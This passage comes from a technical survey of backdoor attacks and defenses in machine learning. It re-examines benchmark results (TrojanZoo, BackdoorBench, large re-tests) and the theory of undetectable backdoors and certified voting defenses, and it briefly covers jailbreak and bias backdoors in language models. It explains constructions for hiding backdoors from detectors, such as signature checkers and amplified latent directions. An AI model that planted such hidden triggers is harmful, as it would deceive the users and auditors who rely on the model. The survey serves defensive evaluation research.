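Attack papers now also test other groups' defenses on such models. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) tests BEAT, which looks for backdoors while the model is in use, on three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests CROW, which is meant to remove a backdoor from the model, and CleanGen, which leaves the model unchanged. It uses the original code and settings for both, so any poor result is less likely to come from a faulty copy of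 the defense.

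## Benchmarks and re-tests with existing attacks

Readers can't tell which of two defenses is better by comparing papers that use different attacks, datasets and settings. A benchmark suite runs every defense against the same attacks on the same datasets and scores the results with the same metrics. Usually someone other than the defense's designer can run the test. But most attacks in a suite come from earlier papers, and testers use them in the same form against every defense. A benchmark therefore tests a defense against known attacks in a new setting, but not against an attacker who knows how the defense works.

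### Two shared test suites

In December 2020, Pang, Zhang and colleagues presented *TROJANZOO*, which they believed was the first open platform for testing backdoor attacks and defenses together. It contained 12 attacks and 15 defenses, and their experiments used eight of the attacks and 12 of the defenses.

Pang and colleagues found that the strongest defenses made models less accurate on clean inputs. Adversarial training was the most robust method for repairing models, and a method that maps each input back toward ordinary images was the most robust way of altering inputs. Both reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 11 percentage points, even when the model had no backdoor. Fine-Pruning reduced it by only 0.1 points but didn't work well against two attacks that optimize the backdoor over all of a model's neurons. Pang and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks, which most benchmarks leave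 out. They report that most defenses were ineffective against these, and that combining different kinds, such as a model scanner and an input filter, helped considerably.

The attacks varied just as much. With a small trigger that was 80% transparent, BadNets had an attack success rate (ASR) of 72.4% on CIFAR-10. On larger photographs in ten classes, a bigger trigger of the same transparency reached only 11.4%, which is close to chance, so a defense tested against it would appear fully effective even if it did nothing.

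BackdoorBench, from 2022, is the suite that later papers often use. It has 16 attacks and a public leaderboard covering several datasets, networks and poisoning rates. Its rating combines the benefit and cost of a defense:

rating = ½ × [max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1].

A defense that stops the attack completely at no cost scores 1, and one that changes nothing scores 0.5.

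*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) ran BackdoorBench's code repeatedly at a 10% poisoning rate. Fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD reduced the attack success rate of BadNets to 5% or less in all 33 runs. The same three repairs did so in 1 of 69 runs against four other existing attacks. BadNets is one of the two most common attacks in the defense literature, so a repair can look reliable in many papers and still fail against most of the attacks in the suite.

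### Detectors outside their original settings

In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested three well-known model scanners while changing the task, the network or the training settings. They tested Neural Cleanse and ABS only on small fixed triggers that work on any image, since both are claimed to detect those.

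Neural Cleanse finds, for each class, the smallest pattern that moves other images into that class. It suspects a backdoor if one pattern is unusually small, which it measures with an anomaly index:

index = (median size − smallest size) / (1.4826 × median distance from the median).

Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor when its index is above 2. Suppose a model has two classes, with patterns of size 10 and 50. The median is 30, and both sizes are 20 away from it, so the index is 20 / (1.4826 × 20), or 0.67. Any other pair of different sizes gives the same index. Neural Cleanse therefore clears every two-class model, even one with a backdoor.

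Neural Cleanse also struggled with deep networks. Qiu and colleagues trained a clean and a backdoored model for each of eight combinations of network and dataset. Neural Cleanse told the two apart in only one case, flagged both in two, and cleared both in the other five. With only one pair of models per case, these counts could easily change, but the two models' anomaly indices generally moved closer together as the networks got deeper.

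The second scanner, ABS, looks for individual neurons that can push many inputs into one class. It caught backdoors when half of the training images were poisoned. At 11%, it missed the backdoor, although the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time. Qiu and colleagues suspect that a lower poisoning rate spreads the backdoor over many neurons. They then forced it to spread by fine-tuning a clean model on poisoned images while keeping every weight within 0.01 of its original value. ABS gave these models nearly the same scores as clean ones. This last case is better described as an adaptive attack that defeats ABS within its threat model, because it deliberately violates the assumption ABS depends on, although Qiu and colleagues write that none of their cases are adaptive attacks.

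The third scanner, MNTD, is a classifier trained on thousands of small clean and backdoored models. Its designers measured how often a backdoored model scores higher than a clean one. But a user with one model to check needs a cutoff score, and when Qiu and colleagues set the cutoff using the training models, MNTD was correct about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The scores also depended on the length of training. In one test, where the clean models had twice as many passes over the data as the backdoored ones, a backdoored model scored higher than a clean one only 13.3% of the time.

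Designers can adjust a detector until it does well on a public benchmark's test models. Trojan-detection competitions ("trojan" is another word for backdoor) reduce this problem by scoring detectors on models that the entrants haven't seen. But the organizers don't tailor the backdoors to any particular detector, so the detectors that Yan and colleagues studied could do well on models from a TrojAI competition and still miss backdoors planted with different training settings. A good competition result shows that a detector works on new models from the same source, but an attacker can use a different source.

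### Thousands of runs on larger datasets

Abad and colleagues ran a much larger re-test alongside their literature survey. They tested 16 defenses with public code that still runs against five existing attacks, using four networks and three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K). ImageNet-1K has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. One network was a vision transformer, a design that few backdoor papers had tested. The poisoning rates were 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. They report over 3,000 experiments, and the 2,798 successful runs in the main comparison took more than 170 days of computing time.

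The defenses faced less varied attacks than the results make it appear. On MNIST and ImageNet-1K, AdvDoor and Narcissus had an ASR below 6% without any defense, so only BadNets, Blend and WaNet tested the defenses there. Narcissus is also missing from the CIFAR-100 results at poisoning rates above 1%, because it needs images that already belong to the target class, and each class makes up only 1% of that dataset.

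The table averages the CIFAR-100 results over attacks and networks. Without an attack or a defense, the four networks averaged about 80% clean accuracy. Some runs crashed or timed out, so the rows don't all cover the same cases.

| Defense | ASR, 0.5% poison | ASR, 1% | ASR, 5% | ASR, 20% | Clean accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% | 69.1% |
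| Incompatibility clustering | 55.9% | 65.7% | 80.0% | 95.1% | 69.2% |
| BadExpert | 66.8% | 73.9% | 87.9% | 98.7% | 82.4% |
| Meta-Sift | 8.3% | 22.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% | 12.6% |
| I-BAU | 24.6% | 24.6% | 25.9% | 26.2% | 39.6% |
| NAD | 32.0% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 25.0% | 68.3% |
| PDB | 34.3% | 36.7% | 22.0% | 20.7% | 71.6% |
| Trap and Replace | 26.7% | 18.1% | 17.9% | 17.5% | 55.3% |

The ASR after Spectral Signatures rose from 41.4% to 95.3% as the poisoning rate increased from 0.5% to 20%. Adaptive attacks had already broken this filter, but the new result is weaker evidence against it than it looks. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and four of the five attacks relabel their poisoned images. If all the poisoned images get the same label, a poisoning rate of 0.5% adds 250 of them to a class of 500, making a third of the class poisoned. The poisoned share is half at a 1% rate and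 about 96% at 20%, where the clean images become the outliers. Tran and colleagues had tested the filter with 5% or 10% of the target class poisoned.

The attacks seem to get stronger at higher poisoning rates. Without a defense, Blend had an average attack success rate (ASR) of about 59% and WaNet about 43%, probably because many attacks at low poisoning rates never planted a working backdoor. Abad and colleagues don't report results without a defense at each rate, so it is unclear how much the filter helped at 0.5%. Over all four rates, Spectral Signatures seems to have done very little, with an average ASR of about 70%, compared with roughly 74% without a defense.

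NAD and PDB, which plants its own protective backdoor during training, did better at high poisoning rates than at low ones. Min and colleagues saw the same pattern when they repaired models by fine-tuning. But NAD and PDB may have done better partly because the tests at higher rates didn't include Narcissus, one of the hardest attacks to stop.

ImageNet-1K caused much worse problems. The next table gives the averages at a poisoning rate of 1%.

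| Defense | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Sift | 0.2% | 70.8% |
| BadExpert | 57.3% | 76.8% |
| CBD | 27.8% | 32.7% |
| Scale-Up | 84.7% | 19.6% |
| Spectral Signatures | 84.6% | 16.0% |
| Trap and Replace | 2.9% | 14.6% |
| I-BAU | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Reback | 57.1% | 0.1% |
| NAD | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A clean accuracy of 0.1% is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. NAD had an attack success rate of 50% even on unpoisoned data, presumably because a ruined model gives every image the same label, which was sometimes the attacker's target. Three other defenses, including PDB and incompatibility clustering, didn't finish within ten hours.

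Only Meta-Sift, which tries to pick out a clean part of the training data, kept accuracy high and ASR low, at most 1.4% at every poisoning rate. Yet on CIFAR-100, an easier dataset, it left models with a clean accuracy of about 12% even without an attack, which suggests that its settings didn't suit that dataset.

Abad and colleagues used the default settings from each defense's code, which they consider the only fair and realistic choice, though they acknowledge that they probably underestimated several defenses. Using defaults is at least more realistic than choosing settings by how well they stop the attack, because a real defender doesn't have the trigger and so can't measure the attack success rate. BackdoorBench uses that rate on test images to decide how many neurons ANP should prune. When Xu, Xu and Zhu used a rule that ignores it, models without a backdoor lost 6.4 percentage points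 of accuracy to ANP, up from 2.5.

Nobody tuned the attacks to the defenses either, although the survey's introduction mentions adaptive attacks. All the failures in the two tables therefore occurred in re-tests with existing attacks.

The results also depended on the network. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace left an ASR of about 7% on one convolutional network and 51% on the transformer. Chance affected the results too. In ten repeated runs of BadNets on a single network, the ASR fluctuated widely for more than half of the defenses. The main charts cover 3,120 combinations of 13 defenses, four networks, three datasets, five attacks and four poisoning rates. Only 2,798 runs succeeded, so most combinations had no more than one successful run, and small differences between defenses are weak evidence that one is better.

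Abad and colleagues measured each defense's consistency by how far its ASR on each dataset was from its average across all the datasets. A defense that left an ASR of 90% on every dataset would therefore get a perfect score. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB varied least, but the first two had ruined most models on ImageNet-1K, and PDB hadn't produced any results there.

### Attacks depend on the setup too

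A weak attack makes any defense look good, so a benchmark needs attacks that work in its setting. *Just How Toxic Is Data Poisoning?* (2021) found that the success of poisoning attacks depends heavily on how researchers test them. For example, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time on undefended CIFAR-10 models in Geiping and colleagues' tests, but only 45% in Yang and colleagues' tests. A defense that lowers the rate to 10% has accomplished much more in the first case than in the second.

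Even within one setup, an average can hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2026, first posted in 2025), Xu, Zhang and colleagues used gradient matching on 100 pictures of planes from CIFAR-10. They tried to make the model assign each picture to each of the nine other classes, and repeated each attack eight times with 1% poison. The average attack success rate was 78.94%, but the attack succeeded every time for 58.67% of the 900 picture-class combinations and less than 40% of the time for 17.44%.

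They could predict much of this without running an attack. They trained 100 clean models for 40 passes each and recorded how often a picture received the correct label over all 4,000 checks:

score = (number of correct predictions) / (number of models × number of passes).

Pictures with low scores were easy to poison, with an average attack success rate of 93.83%. For pictures with high scores, the average was as low as 47.28% for some classes. A second measure accounts for the attacker's chosen class by calculating how far one training step would have to move the clean model's parameters for the model to assign the picture to that class.

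Xu, Zhang and colleagues argue that researchers should judge attacks by the hardest targets. That makes sense for an attacker who needs one particular prediction changed. The easiest targets matter more for judging a defense, because an attacker who doesn't mind which picture is misclassified will choose those. If a defense reduces the average attack success rate from 79% to 15%, the attack might now work occasionally on every picture, or it might still work every time on 15% of them.

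The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the network and the training procedure. An attacker who has to prepare the poison on a surrogate model does much worse, according to the 2021 benchmark. The figures therefore apply to a strong attacker, which is appropriate for testing a defense but may overstate the risk in practice.

### What a defense costs a clean model

Benchmarks also compare how much defenses reduce clean accuracy. They usually measure this on the backdoored model, so the result combines the effect of removing the backdoor with the effect the defense would have on any model. To separate the two, Xu, Xu and Zhu trained a twin of each backdoored model with the same settings but essentially no poison, then ran the same defense on both. BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so most of the twins had ten poisoned images, too few to plant a backdoor.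 The twin's loss of accuracy is called the "tare", after the weight of an empty container.

The table gives the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points for CIFAR-10 models with BadNets. A negative number is a gain.

| Defense | Loss on the backdoored model | Loss on the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| NAD | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Fine-Pruning | −0.2 | 1.1 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.5 | 1.3 |
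| ANP | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| SAU | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| I-BAU | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 9.4 | 33.2 |

Fine-Pruning, SAU and I-BAU did more harm to the twin than to the backdoored model. Anti-Backdoor Learning destroyed most twins. It unlearns the images the model learned fastest, which in a twin must be almost all clean.

The twins also revealed a mistake that made some repairs appear to improve accuracy. Training normally ends with smaller and smaller adjustments to the model, which make it more accurate. For three of BackdoorBench's attacks (WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware), the first reduction in adjustment size is scheduled for pass 100, but training stops after 100 passes, so it never takes effect. Fine-tuning then supplies some of the missing training, and the leaderboard shows a gain in accuracy.

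To confirm the cause, Xu, Xu and Zhu swapped the training schedules of WaNet and BadNets and averaged the twins' losses after fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD. The swap turned a gain of 1.84 points into a loss of 0.78 for WaNet, and a loss of 0.50 into a gain of 2.08 for BadNets. The schedule also affected whether the repairs worked. The three repairs removed BadNets in all 33 runs with the normal schedule, but in only 15 of 33 with the faulty one.

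BackdoorBench's rating does not show these accuracy gains, because it counts a gain as zero loss. Some defense papers reported the gains as a benefit of the method. Of 48 defense papers that cite BackdoorBench, two based a claim of no lost accuracy mainly on the affected attacks. One of them, TSBD, reported that average accuracy rose from 91.34% before repair to 91.70% after. Without the two affected results, average accuracy is lower after repair than before.

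None of this changes how the defenses rank against a given attack, since they all start from the same backdoored model. When Xu, Xu and Zhu recalculated the ratings with a twin as the reference, none of the 28 pairs of defenses changed order. Correcting the schedule for WaNet changed the order of three pairs, none of them reliably. Averages over several attacks do change, and so does the explanation for an apparent gain.

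The cost of a defense can also look different to someone who checks many models, few of which have a backdoor. If the share with a backdoor is *p*, the expected loss is

(1 − *p*) × (loss on the twin) + *p* × (loss on the backdoored model).

For SAU with *p* = 1%, this is about 2.7 points, nearly twice the published figure. In the BadNets tests, four pairs of defenses changed places when *p* was below 24%. That finding is tentative, because the researchers made the comparison after seeing the data, and the finding didn't hold for WaNet or Blend.

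### Why a pass proves less than a failure

A failure on re-test refutes a defense's general claim only if the test satisfied the defense's assumptions. The test in which ABS missed a backdoor planted with 11% poison did so, but the one in which Spectral Signatures had to filter a class that was probably 96% poison did not. Poor default settings can also cause a failure, but the defense would still fail for a user who relied on them.

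Passing a benchmark suite shows that a defense stops the suite's attacks under the suite's settings. Designers know those attacks in advance and can keep adjusting a defense until it stops them. SPECTRE and the federated aggregation rule AFA both looked strong against older attacks and then failed against newer ones.

Meta-Sift's success on ImageNet-1K has the same limitation. It stopped three attacks, the newest from 2021, but none was designed to evade its search for clean data. A benchmark could include a separate adaptive attack for each defense, as Mujkanovic and colleagues did for graph networks, but someone would have to understand each defense well enough to design its attack.

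## What theory predicts about detecting and removing backdoors

Attackers have broken backdoor defenses one at a time, which leaves open whether those designs were weak or whether every defense must fail. Theorists have partial answers that depend on what the attacker controls. An attacker who controls training can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, at least in some simple kinds of network. When the attacker can only poison the training data, the proofs mostly favor the defender, but their guarantees hold only for very small amounts of poison.

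### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The company secretly wants to sell applicants a tiny change to their application that guarantees approval, such as different final digits in the loan amount.

Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats part of each application as a message and the rest as its signature, and overrides the model's answer when the signature is valid. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an input that activates the backdoor. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most of cryptography does.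 The method works on any model, but a bank that inspects the model's weights might notice the checker.

The second construction stays hidden even from someone who sees all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random numbers that training never changes. One version predicts

sign of Σ *w_i* cos(2π(*g_i* · *x* + *b_i*)),

where *g_i* and *b_i* are random and training sets only the *w_i*. The company draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret direction hidden in it. Adding the secret key to any input *x* then flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the prediction. To tell these numbers from honest ones, a detector would have to solve a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is hard even for quantum computers. A similar version uses ReLU units, which are common in modern networks, and relies on a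 different hardness assumption.

This limit applies to any efficient detector, including those not yet invented. The attack works even if the company runs the agreed training algorithm on the bank's own data, as long as the company chooses the random numbers. A bank that supplied those numbers and verified the computation would be safe from this attack. The paper claims that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", but its proof for the case where the bank can inspect the weights covers only two kinds of one-layer network.

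### From one hidden layer to modern networks

Later theorists extended the result to arbitrary networks using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, describe this technique as still impractical. They instead plant backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers and claim to prove that these are undetectable. But Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that this proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model with random noise added to its weights. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a test that detects the noise.

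*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger property, undetectability that would hold even against a detector with unlimited computing power.

In May 2026, Eggen and colleagues tried to extend the ReLU construction to two modern networks, ResNet18 and a vision transformer. Their attacker trains the model normally, then finds the direction in its latent representations that best separates a source class from a target class. The network has already learned this direction, so the attacker only has to amplify it by stretching the weights of one late layer along it. The attacker then computes a faint trigger that pushes images in the same direction.

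The experiments covered 16 pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 and three medical image collections. The attack success rate ranged from 85% to 100% and averaged about 93%. The same triggers also worked on clean models about 53% of the time, so more than half of the effect comes from ordinary adversarial examples. The paper calls the loss of clean accuracy minimal, which is fair for the transformer, which lost at most three percentage points, but not for ResNet18, which lost up to nine.

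Neural Cleanse detected none of the 16 backdoors. The paper also reports that no defense neutralized the attack without ruining the model, but some results suggest otherwise. For one pair of tissue types on ResNet18, limiting the size of the weights reduced the attack success rate from 88% to 35%, and the researchers had capped the loss of clean accuracy at 5%. The trigger succeeded 27% of the time even on a clean model, so the defense removed most of the backdoor's added effect.

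The claim that this attack is undetectable is a conjecture. The original proof assumes that the weights and the secret direction are random, but trained weights follow no known distribution, and a detector could estimate this attack's direction from the classes. Eggen and colleagues argue that natural patterns in trained weights would hide the change, at least from a customer who has no clean model for comparison. But they tested the attack only against existing defenses. This is weak evidence because a new defense might detect it, just as a new attack might beat a defense that stops existing ones.

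### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognize a triggered input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean model and the distribution of its inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
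3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model that gives a different answer on the trigger and differs from the clean model on at most a share *ε* of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean model with an ordinary input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to say which.

The attacker can change the model in any way, so the game covers attackers who control training. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose both the model and the trigger could make the two cases look identical.

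The defender's strategy is to label a random sample of inputs with the suspect model, train a new model on them, and compare the two models' answers on the input in question. Few of the random inputs will be ones the attacker changed, so the new model will probably give the clean answer. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. With unlimited computing time, the best possible chance of winning is

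max(½, 1 − Θ(*dε*)),

where Θ hides a constant factor and *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of this type can label in every possible way. If *d* is 100 and the backdoor changes one input in a million, the strategy in the proof uses samples of about 200,000 inputs and errs about 0.15% of the time at most. If the backdoor changes 1% of inputs, the proof guarantees nothing better than guessing. Large neural networks have a very high VC dimension, so the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers.

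Defense is possible in realistic computing time for any type of model that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. For some types, defense is easier than learning. In a decision tree of limited size, for example, a branch that affects very few inputs has to be deep, so the defender can flag inputs that end up deep in the tree. But for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits, Christiano and colleagues prove that there is no efficient defense, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist. This means an attacker can build some circuits that hide a trigger, but the proof doesn't show that ordinary training produces networks equally hard to defend.

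### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, propose removing backdoors without detecting them, which they compare to washing your hands to remove germs you can't see. Their approach builds on an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds incorrectly on 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the results. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gives the wrong answer when asked for *x* + *y* directly.

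The same idea works on a model when the correct outputs are close to a linear function of the inputs. To estimate the correct output for a suspicious input without running the model on it, the defender picks two random points on a line through that input and extrapolates linearly from the model's outputs at those points. The defender repeats this many times and takes the median estimate. The attacker can choose the suspicious input but not the random points, and the model has to handle most of those points correctly to be accurate at all.

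The basic method magnifies errors. With *n* features, the model's answers on most inputs must be within *δ*/(20*n*) of the linear function to guarantee a final answer within *δ*. For 100 features and a final error of at most 1, the model's error on most inputs must be at most 0.0005. Under extra assumptions about noise in the true labels, a second method magnifies errors less. Other versions handle polynomials and some simple yes-or-no functions, such as shallow decision trees.

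These proofs assume nothing about how the attacker built the model, so they cover attackers who control training and backdoors that are undetectable. They do assume that the attacker does not determine the true labels and that those labels follow a simple pattern. A photograph's class is not close to a linear function of its pixels, so the results don't yet give a way to clean an image classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence for real-world models preliminary.

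Another approach in the 2022 paper is to average the model's answers over noisy copies of the input. This removes the effect of small triggers, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. The paper also proves that an attacker can rewrite any network so that further gradient descent doesn't change it, which would defeat repair by ordinary fine-tuning. It is an open question whether the backdoors that survive full inspection can also be made to survive fine-tuning.

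### What a poison-only attacker can hide

These impossibility proofs assume an attacker who chooses the weights or the random numbers used in training, so they don't explain why attackers who can only poison the data have broken so many filters. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted by poisoning would "likely fail to be undetectable", citing Spectral Signatures. Adaptive attacks have since evaded that filter, which weakens their argument, but the proofs don't imply that building a better filter would require breaking any cryptography.

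Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that any filter for backdoored training data must rely on assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels correct. A model trained on these pictures tended to classify other things as cats when they had a hat. But the same pictures could have been collected without any intent to attack, and no algorithm can distinguish the two cases from the data alone. Some backdoors also occur without an attacker. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify the whole picture as a tennis ball.

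This argument rests on examples and doesn't formally prove that filters must fail. A filter could still work if its assumption, unlike latent separability, holds for the attacks that matter.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*), where *g*(*k*) is the model's average performance on examples with the feature after training on *k* such examples. They argue that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would make a better backdoor. But an attacker may be satisfied with a weaker trigger that still works, especially if nobody else knows about it.

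*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker cannot use poisoned data to plant a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. The result assumes that the attacker's secret rule for which inputs count as triggers affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, and that the defender has equally many labeled examples. If training on the poisoned examples teaches the model the rule, the defender can run the same training and learn it too.

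Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger rule depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the attacker's model applied it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, neither model did better than chance.

The defender needs representative examples of triggered inputs, which defenders usually lack. The theorem also covers only reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It doesn't cover poison optimized to work with a secret key, or attacks that use different triggers in training and at test time, as Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch do.

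### A guarantee based on voting

Certified defenses don't need to recognize poison. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed the best-known method, a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data.

Suppose a defender splits 50,000 pictures into 50 parts. For a new picture, 28 models vote "truck", 12 vote "car", and 10 vote for other classes. A poisoned picture added to the training set goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. The worst it can do is turn a "truck" vote into a "car" vote, which cuts the lead of 16 by two. After seven such changes, "truck" still wins by 21 to 19. An eighth would produce a tie. The number of added or removed examples that can't change the result is

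⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*)/2⌋,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Altering an existing picture counts as two changes, because it removes one picture and adds another, possibly in a different part.

No adaptive attack can break this guarantee within its limits, because the calculation assumes that the attacker fully controls every model trained on any poison. The attacker also can't move clean pictures between parts, since each picture's part depends only on its own content. An attack could succeed only by exceeding those limits or exploiting a mistake in the implementation, such as training that gives different results on the same data.

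An aggregation defense guarantees that poison won't change the model's prediction, but the prediction may still be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this guarantee protects against a backdoor only if the trigger wouldn't also fool models trained on clean data.

The table shows how many training images could be added or removed while the method still guaranteed a correct answer on half of the test images.

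| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Changes withstood | Share of training set | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 0.85% | 93.4% |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 0.05% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 0.02% | 70.2% |

The adaptive attacks on latent filters used at least 300 altered CIFAR-10 images, far more than the nine changes covered by the proof. Voting might still stop them, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. Splitting the data into more parts allows a larger lead in the vote but leaves each model with less data. With 250 parts on CIFAR-10, the number of changes withstood fell to five and clean accuracy to 55.7%. The limits are much higher if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn from all the images without their labels. A version designed for this case withstood 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 with 89.0%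 clean accuracy.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) raises the limits by using each training example in several models. But if the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, no defense can beat voting with the most data-efficient learning method by more than a constant factor. Khaddaj and colleagues give an intuitive reason why defenses are limited: models need some features that appear in only a few training examples, so a defense that ignores anything that rare loses accuracy.

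Theorists are still improving the calculations. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) takes into account how each model learns. In some cases, this gives stronger guarantees against changed labels when the training data is split into 10 parts than the calculation without that knowledge gives with 1,000 parts. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) covers changes to the training data and the test input together, though its experiments still use MNIST and CIFAR-10. All of these guarantees require the defender to control training, so they can't help a customer who receives a finished model.

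## Comparison with the record of adversarial-example defenses

The proofs don't show how many practical defenses would survive a determined attacker. Researchers have tested this for longer on defenses against adversarial examples. Designers of these defenses usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them within a fixed limit. A common limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 per pixel, or about 3% of the brightness range. A successful attack lowers robust accuracy, whereas it raises the ASR in tests of backdoor defenses.

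### Ten detectors

By 2017, most attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, so several teams tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose such defenses. Because they took the earliest papers, they had little room to pick easy targets.

They began with a strong attack that ignored the detectors, and six of the ten did much worse than their designers had reported. They then wrote an attack for each detector, which searched for an altered image *x*′ that would

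minimize ‖*x*′ − *x*‖² + *c* · *ℓ*(*x*′),

where *x* is the original image, *ℓ* is small when *x*′ fools both the model and the detector, and *c* sets the balance between the two terms. All ten detectors failed. Five made the model no more robust, three helped slightly, and two helped only on simple datasets.

One of the defenses added an eleventh class to a handwritten-digit classifier and trained the classifier to put adversarial examples in that class. The defense caught 98.5% of attacks by someone who didn't know about it. An attacker who knew about it succeeded every time and had to alter the images only about 10% more than without the defense.

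Carlini and Wagner found that the obvious choice of loss function *ℓ* often made a detector look far more robust than it was, so a designer could run an adaptive test in good faith and still overestimate the detector's robustness.

### Obfuscated gradients

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the model's error. The attacker repeats the step

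*x*_new = Proj(*x* + *α* · normalize(∇*L*(*x*, *y*))),

where *L* is the model's error on image *x* with true label *y*, *α* is the step size, and Proj moves the image back within the allowed limit.

A defense has obfuscated gradients if its design makes the attacker's gradient useless without making the model any harder to fool. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. Changing a pixel from 0.62 to 0.63 leaves the rounded value at 0.6, so the gradient is zero and the attack stops, even though changing the pixel to 0.66 would raise the rounded value to 0.7. The attacker can get past this by rounding as usual when running the model but ignoring the rounding when calculating the gradient. If the defense instead makes random changes, the attacker can average the gradient over many of them.

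*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* looked for this flaw in nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018. They covered nearly all of that year's ICLR defenses presented as secure against an attacker with full access to the model. The study left out two certified defenses and one presented as secure only against attackers without such access. It included one detection method whose designers said it wasn't meant as a defense.

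Seven of the nine defenses had obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, all within the original threat models. The table gives four examples.

| Defense | Dataset | Robust accuracy claimed | Robust accuracy measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
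| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. Its designers reported that adversarial examples made for a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, while their own attack, which had full access to the defended model, reduced it only to 80%. They did not recognize this as a warning sign. An attacker with more information should do at least as well, so their attack must have been failing to find adversarial examples that existed.

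Two of the nine defenses held up. One was adversarial training, which kept 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding thermometer encoding lowered that accuracy. The other was a variant of adversarial training whose designers claimed only 16% robust accuracy, at half the usual limit on pixel changes.

### Thirteen defenses, most of them with adaptive tests

Designers of adversarial-example defenses responded to these failures by testing more carefully. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of these defenses with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Abad and colleagues found such tests in 58% of backdoor defense papers from 2018 to 2025.

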